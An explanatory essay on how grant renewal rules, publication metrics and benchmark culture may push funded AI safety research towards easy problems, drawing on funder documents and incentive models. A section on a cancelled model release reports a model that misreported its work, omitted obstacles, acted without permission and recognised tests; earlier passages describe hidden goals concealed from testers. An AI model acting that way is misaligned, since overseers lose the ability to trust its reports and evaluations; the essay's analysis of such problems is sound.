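# How publication metrics and benchmarks steer funded AI safety research

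## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or goals that their makers never intended. Companies do part of this work with their own staff. Much of the rest depends on grants from government agencies and private foundations, and because most grants last only a few years, researchers keep coming back to funders for more. Critics say that this arrangement steers the field towards small, safe improvements. Their claim has four steps:

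1. Funders judge researchers by papers, citations and scores on standard tests.
2. Researchers respond to this, and so do the reviewers who read their papers and proposals.
3. Work moves towards problems that produce papers and scores quickly.
4. The hard problems of alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want) lose money and people.

Each step can be true while the next is false. Funders might count papers, yet researchers who care about a hard problem might pursue it anyway and publish something easier on the side. Work might drift towards quick results for reasons unrelated to grants, such as a new technique that makes those results easier to get. The last step is that hard problems get less attention than they would under other rules. A count of papers alone can't show this, because nobody has observed what would happen under those rules.

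### How a grant runs

A funder publishes a call, a document that names a topic, a sum of money and a deadline. Researchers respond with proposals that set out the question, the method, the budget and their own record. The funder sends each proposal to outside experts, and a review panel ranks them all. Good proposals usually outnumber the awards, so panels have to choose between proposals of nearly equal merit, and a long list of papers is an easy reason to give for preferring one. Private foundations often skip the panel and let one programme officer decide.

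During the award, the researchers typically file a yearly report listing papers, talks, software and the students they have taken on. Near the end, they may apply for a renewal, which is a further award to the same people that depends partly on what the earlier one produced. Funders differ in how much weight they give that record. The counts in it (papers, citations, acceptances at selective venues) are publication metrics.

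A grant's renewal schedule limits which problems a team can show results on. In an invented but ordinary case, a three-year award starts in January 2027, and the renewal application is due in March 2029, nine months before the money ends. To list a conference paper as accepted by then, the team has to submit it by about September 2028, twenty months after the award starts. If the work depends on a doctoral student who arrives in September 2027, that student has one year to learn the subject and get a result. A team working on a problem that needs four years of false starts would have no results to report in the renewal application, however important the problem is.

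### How a machine-learning result gets published

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most current AI, publish more at conferences than in journals. They usually first post a preprint, a full paper that no reviewer has yet checked, on a public server such as arXiv. They also submit the paper to one of the large annual conferences, the most prestigious of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A few reviewers score the paper, the authors reply, and the conference makes a decision a few months after submission. These conferences reject most submissions.

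Many such papers centre on a table that lists methods in rows and benchmarks in columns, with the best score in each column in bold. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or methods. A field has a benchmark culture when it treats a better score on a shared benchmark as the normal form of a research contribution. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits shared benchmarks, along with the release of code and data, with making results in mainstream AI comparable and giving the field a baseline of credibility. An outsider can often see within minutes whether a new method beat the old one.

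Papers, citations and scores don't always rise together. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, found that 36% of them circulated only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether trick wording can make a chatbot comply. It had more than 2,600 citations without peer review. A funder who counts citations would rate it highly, but one who counts conference acceptances would give it no credit.

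*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews with people in a neighbouring field, who apply AI to social problems. One complained that academic computer science had come to reward a very high number of publications. Another added trivial hardness theorems (proofs that a problem is difficult for any computer to solve) to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers, although the theorems did nothing for the project's aims. These are a few voices, and their subject was not safety. The critics' claim also requires a stronger response than the second researcher's, in which people drop a topic rather than pad a paper.

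### Robustness, fairness, hidden goals and scalable oversight

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving correctly on unusual or deliberately altered inputs. A spam filter is robust if it still catches a message after the sender has changed "free money" to "fr3e m0ney". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term more broadly and counts as robustness research anything that helps systems withstand hazards, including rare events that nobody planned for.

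Fairness research often relies on a fairness metric, a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. Among applicants who would repay, the system rejects 10% of men and 25% of women. One common metric is the gap between those two rates, here 15 percentage points, and a researcher who finds a way to reduce it to 5 has a publishable result.

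A hidden goal is an objective that an AI system pursues but does not reveal in its ordinary behaviour or statements. For example, a shopping assistant might call itself neutral and compare prices honestly nearly all the time, but nudge buyers towards one seller whenever the purchase is large and nobody seems likely to check. Someone who read its answers to a hundred everyday questions would find nothing odd.

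Scalable oversight is the set of methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. For example, suppose a shopkeeper who cannot read Japanese has an AI system translate a supply contract for a firm in Osaka. She can see that the result looks like a contract, but not whether clause 14 still means what she agreed to. A second system could translate it back for her, which would help unless both systems make the same mistake.

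### Why hidden goals and oversight have no answer key

For the spam filter and the bank, most of the right answers are already known. People have labelled thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and the bank's records show who repaid, at least among those it lent to. A researcher can therefore test a new method and have a score within about a day.

Nobody holds such a list for the shopping assistant. If testers search for a hidden goal and find none, their report reads the same whether the assistant has none or they missed it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that researchers must write down the true objective exactly before they can score how closely a system's objective matches it. If they could measure the gap reliably, they could use the measure to build a better objective, so the exercise is circular.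 The paper also cites earlier work by Dotan and Milli, who argued that benchmarks shape what a field counts as progress. On that view, a problem without a benchmark yields no scores and also looks less like proper research.

The circularity argument works best against a complete measure of alignment. It does not rule out partial checks, because a person can notice that an assistant lied about a price without a full theory of human values. Oversight methods are hard to test by definition, because a shopkeeper who had a correct translation for comparison would not need one. Researchers get around both problems by building test cases in which they know the answer but the people or methods being tested do not. For example, they train a goal into a model and ask a second team to find it. Such cases take time to build, and success on them may not carry over to goals that nobody deliberately trained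 into a model.

Navaie calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence" problem, meaning that researchers have to justify the belief that an unacceptable failure will not happen. This is hard to do by testing. If a tester runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failure, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system that handles ten million requests a day could stay under that limit and still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a system with a hidden goal might not do.

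Navaie concludes from this that rewards for novelty and fast publication favour average-case improvements and so give too little weight to rare disasters. The argument is about incentives and comes with only a little data. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

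In a larger count, peer-reviewed safety research does lean towards problems with answer keys. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023, added influential papers by following citations, and kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that go wrong on messy data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

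This doesn't prove that work has moved towards quick results, because the review is a snapshot and can't show change over time. Its safety search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so it picked up robustness papers but missed fairness papers that used none of those words. It also left out most preprints and the online forums where a good deal of alignment work appears.

### Tractable, hard and important

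A problem is tractable if it is likely to yield a checkable result within the term of one grant. Tractability does not measure how much good the result would do. Keeping a car's pedestrian detector working in fog and raising a score from 98.1 to 98.3 on an old image test are both tractable, but the first could save lives and the second would benefit hardly anyone. Difficulty is no better a guide to value, because a team with nothing to show after five years may be working on a deep problem or may be stuck on a bad idea, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Some problems that are out of reach in two years are manageable in six, so a funder partly decides which problems are tractable by setting the length of the grant.

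Research on robustness and fairness addresses real harms. When a biased system denies someone a loan, we can recognize the harm without any theory about future AI. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) goes much further and argues that insufficiently fair AI could contribute to the collapse of society if people hand it too many critical functions. The argument is speculative, but it concerns systems already in common use, and its proponents think that misaligned advanced AI also deserves serious attention. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating safety as mainly about existential risk drives away researchers who come to it from other directions.

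The dispute is about what kind of research funders get when they reward papers and benchmark scores. They might get the best available work on robustness, fairness and alignment. Critics expect them to get whatever produces papers and high scores fastest, and compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A cancelled model release shows why the harder problems now matter in practice. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

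The details come from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from slacking when a task gets difficult. Both faults matter for oversight because a person who hands over a long task relies largely on the model's own account of what happened.

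On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had scrapped. The week before scrapping that model, the company had announced a pause in training its most capable systems. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a release. On most alignment tests the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, so the problem of honest reporting remains. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores harder to trust. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's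 *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In early tests the model was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules, which suggests that robustness, supposedly the easier problem, is some way from solved too.

None of this shows that any of these models has a hidden goal. OpenAI's testers saw the faults directly in the model's behaviour, and they could measure dishonest reporting well enough to stop a product launch. This counts against the idea that hard problems yield no usable scores. But the testers worked for the company that built the model, had access to it before release, and didn't have to satisfy a panel to get their funding renewed.

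## What grant reviewers count when they renew funding

The first step of the critics' claim is the easiest to check, because public funders publish their application rules. A researcher who wants more money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, has to list the papers that came out of the last award. NSF doesn't ask for citation counts or benchmark scores or set a minimum number of papers, and reviewers decide for themselves how much the list matters. The written rules therefore support the claim for publications but not for citations or benchmark scores.

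### What NSF asks for

NSF's proposal instructions, *Chapter II*, require every project leader who holds an NSF award, or had one that ended in the past five years, to describe the results under the heading "Results from Prior NSF Support", even if the award is unrelated to the new proposal. Someone with several awards reports only on the most closely related one. The account can take up to five of the project description's fifteen pages. It covers what the team found, how the work benefited society, which papers resulted, and other products such as data, software or models. If the award produced no papers, the applicant must write "No publications were produced under this award."

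That sentence doesn't disqualify anyone. Applicants can use the same pages to describe an unpublished result or explain why an approach failed. But the sentence is uncomfortable to write when rivals can fill the space with references.

NSF's *Chapter V* requires a team seeking renewal to prepare its proposal as fully as if it were applying for the first time, and the proposal competes with all others. NSF funded 8,377 of the 43,532 proposals it evaluated in fiscal year 2025, or 19%, according to figures that Monmouth University took from the agency's financial report.

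A second, optional format, called accomplishment-based renewal, comes closest to what critics describe. The team replaces the fifteen-page description with a plan of at most four pages, a note on the students and junior researchers it has trained, and copies of up to six papers from the previous funding period. Past papers therefore replace most of the argument about future work. Two of the six may still be awaiting publication, but a journal or conference must have accepted them, so a preprint alone doesn't qualify. The papers can include closely related research that someone else funded. A team can't use this format twice in a row.

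NSF may soon end accomplishment-based renewal. It said in a notice that it had postponed the planned 2026 edition of its guide to wait for new government-wide grant rules. In June 2026 it published a draft replacement that removed this format, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* and University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies* (2026). NSF took comments on a revised draft until 27 November 2026 and expects the new requirements to take effect in early 2027. Until then the 2024 guide applies, and applicants who choose accomplishment-based renewal still submit their papers.

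If the final text follows the June draft, every renewal will need a full proposal, which would weaken the formal link between past papers and new funding. But the draft also dropped NSF's Special Creativity Extensions, which, as R&D World reported, let the agency extend promising projects past their end date. A team working on a slow problem might miss those more, since an extension gives it time without having to compete again.

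During the award, the team files a yearly report, which an NSF programme officer reads and approves. NSF's *Chapter VII* (2024) lists the report's headings, which include accomplishments, products, and changes or problems. The officer doesn't grade the report against a target number of papers, but if the final report is overdue, NSF holds up any pending proposals from the project's leaders. The same chapter lets researchers follow an interesting lead or switch to a more promising method as long as they notify NSF, though they need permission to change the project's objectives.

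### NIH, Horizon Europe and UKRI

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes the publication record more prominent than NSF does, though few AI safety teams depend on NIH because it funds medical research. An applicant for renewal must attach a separate list of everything the project has published since its last competitive review. *Progress Report Publication List*, a guide from the hospital group Legacy Health for its own researchers, says the list has no page limit and can include accepted manuscripts and patents. The applicant also describes progress in the proposal and files an interim report, according to *Progress Reports* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

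Universities coach their staff on how to write progress reports for grant renewals. The template in the University of Iowa's *NIH Progress Reports for Competitive Renewal Applications* (2025) opens with one sentence about major progress, followed by blanks for the number of papers the grant supported and for a larger total. A comment in the margin recommends a table so that reviewers can grasp the key points quickly. The template reflects the view of a university grants office, not NIH, about what persuades reviewers, so it is modest evidence of their habits.

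The regulation that established Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, lists indicators that include the number of peer-reviewed publications, a citation index adjusted for field, and the share of papers that become core contributions to their field. These indicators measure the programme as a whole and help the European Commission defend its budget, but a single project doesn't pass or fail on them. Expert evaluators score each proposal on excellence, impact and the quality of its plan. Applicants can list up to five publications, datasets or other achievements. According to the proposal form, evaluators won't judge a paper by its journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to the journal's recent articles). A finished project has no general right to a renewal, so its members normally enter a new competition.

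UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees Britain's research councils, separates reporting from selection in a similar way. It has long asked grant holders to record their papers, software, patents and collaborations online every year during the grant and for some years after it ends. Researchers who don't comply can lose access to further funding, but reporting few papers still counts as complying. UKRI uses the records mainly to account for public spending. When a researcher applies again, reviewers assess the new proposal and what the applicant chooses to say about past work.

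### How reviewers use the record

NSF reviewers consider five questions, according to the list reproduced by the University of Arizona. Only one is about the people, namely how well qualified they are to do the work. Another is whether the proposal explores creative or potentially transformative ideas. NSF doesn't attach points to any of the five, so the rules allow a reviewer to rate a team highly for an original plan despite a thin list of papers, or for a strong list of papers despite an unoriginal plan. But NSF says its decisions rest "to a considerable extent" on its evaluation of the lead researchers' knowledge and capabilities, and a publication list is the quickest evidence of both.

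Fewer people now read each proposal. Three to ten outside experts used to be normal, according to an earlier edition of NSF's *Chapter III*. A staff memo of 1 December 2025, reproduced in full in University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* (2025), lowered the minimum from three reviews to two and allowed an NSF staff member to write one of them when NSF cannot get enough outside reviews. McKenzie (2026) also reported the change in *FYI science policy briefs*. The memo attributes it to staff cuts and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. Programme officers can now recommend an award without a panel discussion, and the memo encourages them to reject low-scoring proposals without one.

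It isn't clear whether this change helps or hurts unusual proposals. A programme officer with more discretion could back an odd idea that a committee would have rejected after discussion. But the memo also took away panellists' right to ask for a discussion of a proposal that the officer had set aside. Previously, a panellist who saw promise in a low-scoring proposal could argue for it at the meeting, and a proposal on an unfamiliar problem from a team with few papers probably needs an advocate more than most.

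Papers may also come to matter less under NSF's proposed new rules. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the June draft would send funding recommendations through a review by senior leadership. The draft would also let the agency cut or end awards when its priorities change, even if a team has published many papers.

Direct studies of how panellists use publication lists are harder to find than the rules. Hammarfelt and Rushforth (*Indicators as judgment devices*, 2017) read outside experts' reports on candidates for academic posts in biomedicine and economics at Swedish universities. The experts used citation measures and journal rankings to compare and rank the candidates. Grant panels may behave differently, but the same professors often do both kinds of review. Experiments in other sciences have tested whether reviewers also mark down unfamiliar ideas.

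### A three-year grant, month by month

The invented grant from the previous section started in January 2027, and its renewal application is due in March 2029. NSF requires a renewal application at least six months before the team needs the money, which here means by the end of June 2029. But an older NSF timeline allows six months for a recommendation and another 30 days to process the award, so money from an application sent at the end of June might not arrive until late January 2030, a month after the old grant runs out. NSF aims to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, so a quarter of applicants will wait longer even if it meets that goal. Applying in March gives the team about three extra months to allow for these delays.

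The dates below are based on the assumption that the big machine-learning conferences will keep roughly to their recent calendar and that a team needs two months to turn a result into a paper.

| Date | Month of the grant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1 | The award starts |
| September 2027 | 9 | The doctoral student arrives |
| October 2027 | 10 | The first yearly report is due |
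| March 2028 | 15 | Last month for a result if the team wants two chances at acceptance |
| May 2028 | 17 | NeurIPS deadline |
| July 2028 | 19 | Last month for a result if the team accepts a single chance |
| September 2028 | 21 | NeurIPS decisions arrive; ICLR deadline |
| January 2029 | 25 | ICLR decisions arrive |
| March 2029 | 27 | The team applies for renewal |
| October 2029 | 34 | New money is likely if all goes well |
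| December 2029 | 36 | The old money runs out |

To list an accepted paper, the team needs its result by July 2028, month 19 of 36, when the student will have been there for ten months. Since a rejection is likely, a careful team would aim to have the result by March 2028, six months after the student starts, so that it could submit to NeurIPS in May and try ICLR if the paper is rejected. It would still have little time to resubmit, because NeurIPS decisions and the ICLR deadline fall within days of each other.

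The team would have more time if it applied in June 2029 instead. A paper sent to ICML in January 2029 would normally have a decision by then, so the team could get its research result as late as November 2028. But it would risk a gap in salaries at the turn of the year.

In an ordinary renewal application, the team can describe any result it has on the day it applies, so the formal limit under NSF's rules is March 2029. The team works to the July date, eight months earlier, because it believes reviewers will discount work that no conference has accepted. If that belief is wrong, a funder could relieve much of the pressure by telling applicants so. NSF formally requires acceptance only in the accomplishment-based format.

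A team on a hard problem might also give the student a smaller question that the student can probably answer, while a senior researcher works on the main one. The hard problem would keep its funding but get less of the team's time. How much less would vary from team to team, and a publication list wouldn't show it.

### Degrees, jobs and tenure

The student in this example also has reasons to want a paper by 2028, since she will need several to get a research job and will be competing with people who chose faster topics. Her supervisor, if newly hired at an American university, will usually come up for tenure (a permanent post) in about the sixth year, and the university will ask outside professors to judge the supervisor's record. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (McKiernan et al., 2019) examined the written criteria of a sample of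 universities in the United States and Canada. Documents from 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned journal impact factors or something close to them, usually with approval. The figure doesn't apply directly to computer scientists, who care more about conferences than journals.

The best first-hand accounts of how this feels come from interviews with 26 people in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. The interviews cover work such as building AI tools for homeless people, poor farmers or expectant mothers in rural areas, rather than safety research. They took place between March and August 2025 and averaged about 43 minutes each. Most of the people interviewed worked at universities in richer countries.

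One researcher said that a doctoral student's peers could publish about three papers a year while the student spent months on engineering to get a system into use, "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Another had found no venue for this kind of work early on, and so wrote papers about new methods and included the field work as an application. This researcher put a lot of effort into technical improvements that, by their own account, were not much use. A third described having to find enough novelty to publish while still building something the partner organisation would use.

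*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* concludes that academics are less likely to start or continue projects that don't fit what the field rewards. The interviews make this believable but can't measure it, because the team recruited people who had published in the area. Anyone who gave up early is missing, and the people who stayed mostly describe adapting. The interviewees' difficulty also differs slightly from that of alignment researchers trying to detect hidden goals. The interviewees usually knew what to build, but building it didn't count as research, whereas alignment researchers may work just as long and find nothing.

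These complaints were about conferences, reviewers and doctoral timetables, and had little to do with renewal forms. If they also apply to safety research, a funder that stopped asking for publication lists would remove only part of the pressure, because students would still need publications to get jobs.

### Attempts to change what counts

Many funders and universities have promised to rely less on such measures. A group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) in 2012, and thousands of organisations have signed it. Signatories agree to judge research on its own merits and to stop using journal impact factors to measure the quality of a paper or a person. Machine learning falls slightly outside DORA's main target, because a panellist who is impressed by "three papers at NeurIPS" isn't using an impact factor, but is still judging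 papers by where they were published.

Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, supported by numbers, and to giving up inappropriate uses of publication-based measures. They also agree to recognise a wider range of work, including software, data and training.

The narrative CV is the most practical of these reforms. Applicants replace the full list of papers with short written answers about their contributions to knowledge, to other people's development, to the research community and to society. UKRI has adopted a version of it. A team working on a hard problem can use it to explain what two years of failed attempts ruled out. But the format also rewards people who write well about themselves, and reviewers can still quickly look up how many papers an applicant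 has published.

There is little evidence that signing DORA or adopting narrative CVs has changed who gets money. Signatures show what an institution intends, and surveys of people who have used narrative CVs mostly record whether they liked them. A convincing test would give the same applicants to two sets of reviewers, one with publication lists and one with narrative CVs, and compare the awards. Impact factors were still common in the tenure documents some years after DORA appeared, which is discouraging.

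### Grants that nobody renews

Many AI safety grants have no formal renewal. They come from private foundations and donors as single payments for a project or for a person's time. Some recipients write a short final report, and others just talk to the programme officer. The forms described above don't show how such a funder decides whether to pay again. The funder may have read the work closely and not care where it appeared, or it may look at the list of papers as other funders do.

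Researchers who receive one-off funding may still have to show what they did with it. If the money came from NSF, they must report on it in any proposal they make to the agency over the next five years, even on a different subject. NSF doesn't require this for foundation money. A researcher who spends two years of a donor's money studying hidden goals in AI models has no renewal application to prepare, but if she wants a university job afterwards, the hiring committee will ask what she has published.

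## Why rewarding visible results shifts effort, and when that is right

A funder who pays for visible results can lose work on hard problems in two ways. Researchers may move their hours to whatever will earn the next grant, or they may carry on as before while the funder stops renewing those without visible results. The right fix depends on which is happening, because a better reward does little good if the people who would respond to it have already left.

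### Paying for one task out of two

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this shift in hours for a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is teaching. Test scores measure pupils' basic skills but not their curiosity or creative thinking, so a school that pays teachers for scores may get more drilling and less of everything else.

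In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost for it. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance, x, and pays

wage = αx + β

where β is fixed pay and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. The worker keeps adding effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more. For task i, that condition is

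αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

where tᵢ is the effort on that task and C is the cost of all the worker's effort together.

An employer can't pay by results for a task that nobody can measure, so the α for that task is zero. Suppose the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the burden on the worker depends only on total hours, not on how they are split. An extra hour then adds the same burden on either task. The condition would require that added burden to equal both zero and the reward for measured work, which is impossible if the reward is positive. The worker therefore gains from each hour moved from the unmeasured task to the measured one, until the unmeasured task gets no time.

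Suppose a researcher on a flat salary will happily work 40 hours a week but finds each further hour more tiring than the last. If she works T hours in total, she needs extra pay of (T − 40)²/20 to make up for the effort, so she needs another (T − 40)/10 to work one more hour. If a funder pays her 1 for each hour she spends on papers, she works 50 hours, all on papers. If the funder pays 0.1, she works 41 hours, again all on papers. If the funder pays nothing extra, she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she will agree to spend 30 on a hard problem and 10 on papers. Even a reward of 0.1 therefore moves all 30 of those hours away from the hard problem.

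Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best when a job is worthless unless its unmeasured part gets done. Their example is a home renovation, where the owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail.

Most pairs of tasks are not perfect substitutes. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is then

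α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost, is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour on papers is worth 3 to a funder and an hour on the hard problem is worth 5. If each hour on papers displaces 0.4 hours on the hard problem, the best reward is 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best reward is −1, which means charging people for publishing. If each hour on papers instead adds 0.4 hours on the hard problem, by making it easier to work on, the best reward is 3 + 2 = 5. Much of the disagreement about safety funding is about that fraction. Critics think a quick paper takes time away from the hard problem, while defenders think it builds tools and skills for working on it.

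The model fits grants imperfectly. Funders don't pay by the paper, and researchers who care about a hard problem find working on it rewarding in itself. More seriously, flat pay only works if the employer controls all the rewards. The job market also rewards doctoral students for visible results, so their α stays positive whatever the funder does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy is to split the job. One person takes the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another takes the rest on fixed pay. In a safety lab, one team could compete on robustness benchmarks while another, on flat salaries, looks for hidden goals. They also show that an employer should restrict outside work most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. A funder who followed that advice would ask the second team to turn down side projects that promise quick papers.

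### Losing hard projects without changing anyone's mind

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks selection explains more than incentives do. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two new researchers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has a few toy results, feels he is making progress, and carries on.

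Funders keep paying Bob. If Alice had stayed, they would have seen no output and stopped paying her. Wentworth believes Bob has done nothing for the problem that matters, but progress on that problem is very hard to measure, and anyone can see that Bob has produced something.

As an invented example of how fast this works, suppose a funder starts with 50 easy projects and 50 hard ones. Each grant gives an easy project a 90% chance of a visible result and a hard project a 20% chance, and the funder renews only the projects that produce one.

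| Grants completed | Easy projects left | Hard projects left | Easy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 0.4 | 99% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of easy to hard projects by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, even though nobody in the table changed their mind about what was important or moved any time from one problem to another.

A real funder would spend the freed money on new projects. If it always fills the empty places half with easy projects and half with hard ones, the easy share stops rising at 89%, because at that point equal numbers of easy and hard projects fail. New applicants would see no preference for easy projects, even though most of the projects it funds would be easy. If the original funder, which doesn't replace the projects it drops, also renewed half of the failures regardless of type, the easy share after two rounds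 would be 71% instead of 95%.

Wentworth describes a similar selection of ideas inside companies. In a hypothetical example, the head of an AI lab needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One believes that racing to build advanced AI is incompatible with making it safe, and the other holds a view that can be interpreted as compatible with racing. The lab adopts the second view, though the thinker who holds it may not have changed it to please anyone.

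Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems may well be the right ones to work on. He also assumes that the field has drifted. He links to earlier arguments for that view and says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He therefore explains how the field could drift, but gives doubters little reason to believe that it has.

### Turning away from a problem with no starting point

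Selection acts on people who tried a hard problem, but Wentworth thinks many newcomers never really try, which he calls "flinching away". His example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so some failures would leave no trace and she could never learn from them. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without reliable sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier.

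Carol comes up with any justification for working on an easier version of the problem afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler, say that the easier version is a useful step, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. A longer grant would help Alice but not Carol. Wentworth recommends addressing cases like Carol's by recruiting different people, with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and building a community mostly separate from the existing field.

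The replies under the post are mostly personal impressions, and the commenters disagree. One doubted that people flinch in this way, since anyone who points out a new difficulty tends to win respect for it. Another replied that researchers used to admit it openly. A third, who had met between 100 and 200 safety researchers in about two years, said that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things. A fourth said that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem, but guessed that researchers they didn't know were worse. Each knew a different part of the field, and none had taken a systematic sample.

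Some replies were about funding. One early-career researcher wrote that nearly all junior people have an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped, and would have done so sooner without short grants that called for visible progress. Someone familiar with MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, wanted funding that lasts one or two years, without a six-month deadline. The same person disputed Wentworth's claim that the field mainly recruits through student clubs, since only about a fifth of recent MATS participants were undergraduates.

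Others questioned whether Wentworth knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists have published long lists of disagreements about this. If most of the lists are wrong, a researcher who refuses to switch to easier work may spend ten years on a problem that never mattered, and one commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field as much as streetlighting. Another gave language models as an example of how work that looks easy and irrelevant can turn out to be central. Sceptics long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching with no bearing on real intelligence, and some of the scaling papers that now look most important attracted little notice at first.

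Wentworth conceded in that exchange that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His disagreement with that part of the field is therefore partly about how much time is left.

### Rewarding people who fail first

If short grants drive out people like Alice, a funder might try to pay for exploration directly. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out what such a contract would look like. In its model, a worker has two periods, and in each can do nothing useful, use a known method, or try a new one whose chance of success is unknown. Each period ends in success or failure. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the known one, but a success with it would show that it is better.

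For example, suppose the known method works half the time. The new one either never works or works 80% of the time. The worker tries it once, keeps it if it succeeds and goes back to the known method if it fails. Over two periods, Manso's formula puts the break-even point at

0.5 − (0.5 × 0.3)/(1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.38

where 0.3 is the gap between 80% and 50%. Trying the new method pays as long as its first attempt has at least a 38% chance, even though the known method offers 50%. With six periods in which to use what the worker learns, the break-even chance falls to 20%. It would fall further if colleagues could copy the discovery, and in research they usually can.

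Manso then asks how an employer should pay a worker to explore when the employer can see the results but not the method used. Rewarding early success is a mistake, because the known method is the surest way to get it. In the contract he derives, a worker who fails first and succeeds later earns more than one who succeeds first and fails later. If the new method is so risky that an early failure is good evidence that the worker tried it, even a worker who fails twice may earn more than one who succeeds first and fails later. A worker who succeeds both times earns the most.

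A series of short contracts can't do this as cheaply, and sometimes can't do it at all. If the first contract pays for success, the worker uses the known method, and if it pays for failure, the worker does nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive. A three-year grant with a renewal decision is a short contract with a threat of dismissal attached, so on Manso's account it suits repeating methods that already work. A later section covers studies of whether real funders who tolerate failure get bolder science.

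The model supports work on hard alignment problems less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, the worker needs prompt feedback and goes back to the known method after a failure, so the tolerance for failure doesn't last forever. Second, the employer must eventually be able to recognise success. If nobody could tell in year six whether a method had found a real hidden goal, the employer would have no basis for paying the long-term reward.

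### When the easy project is the better bet

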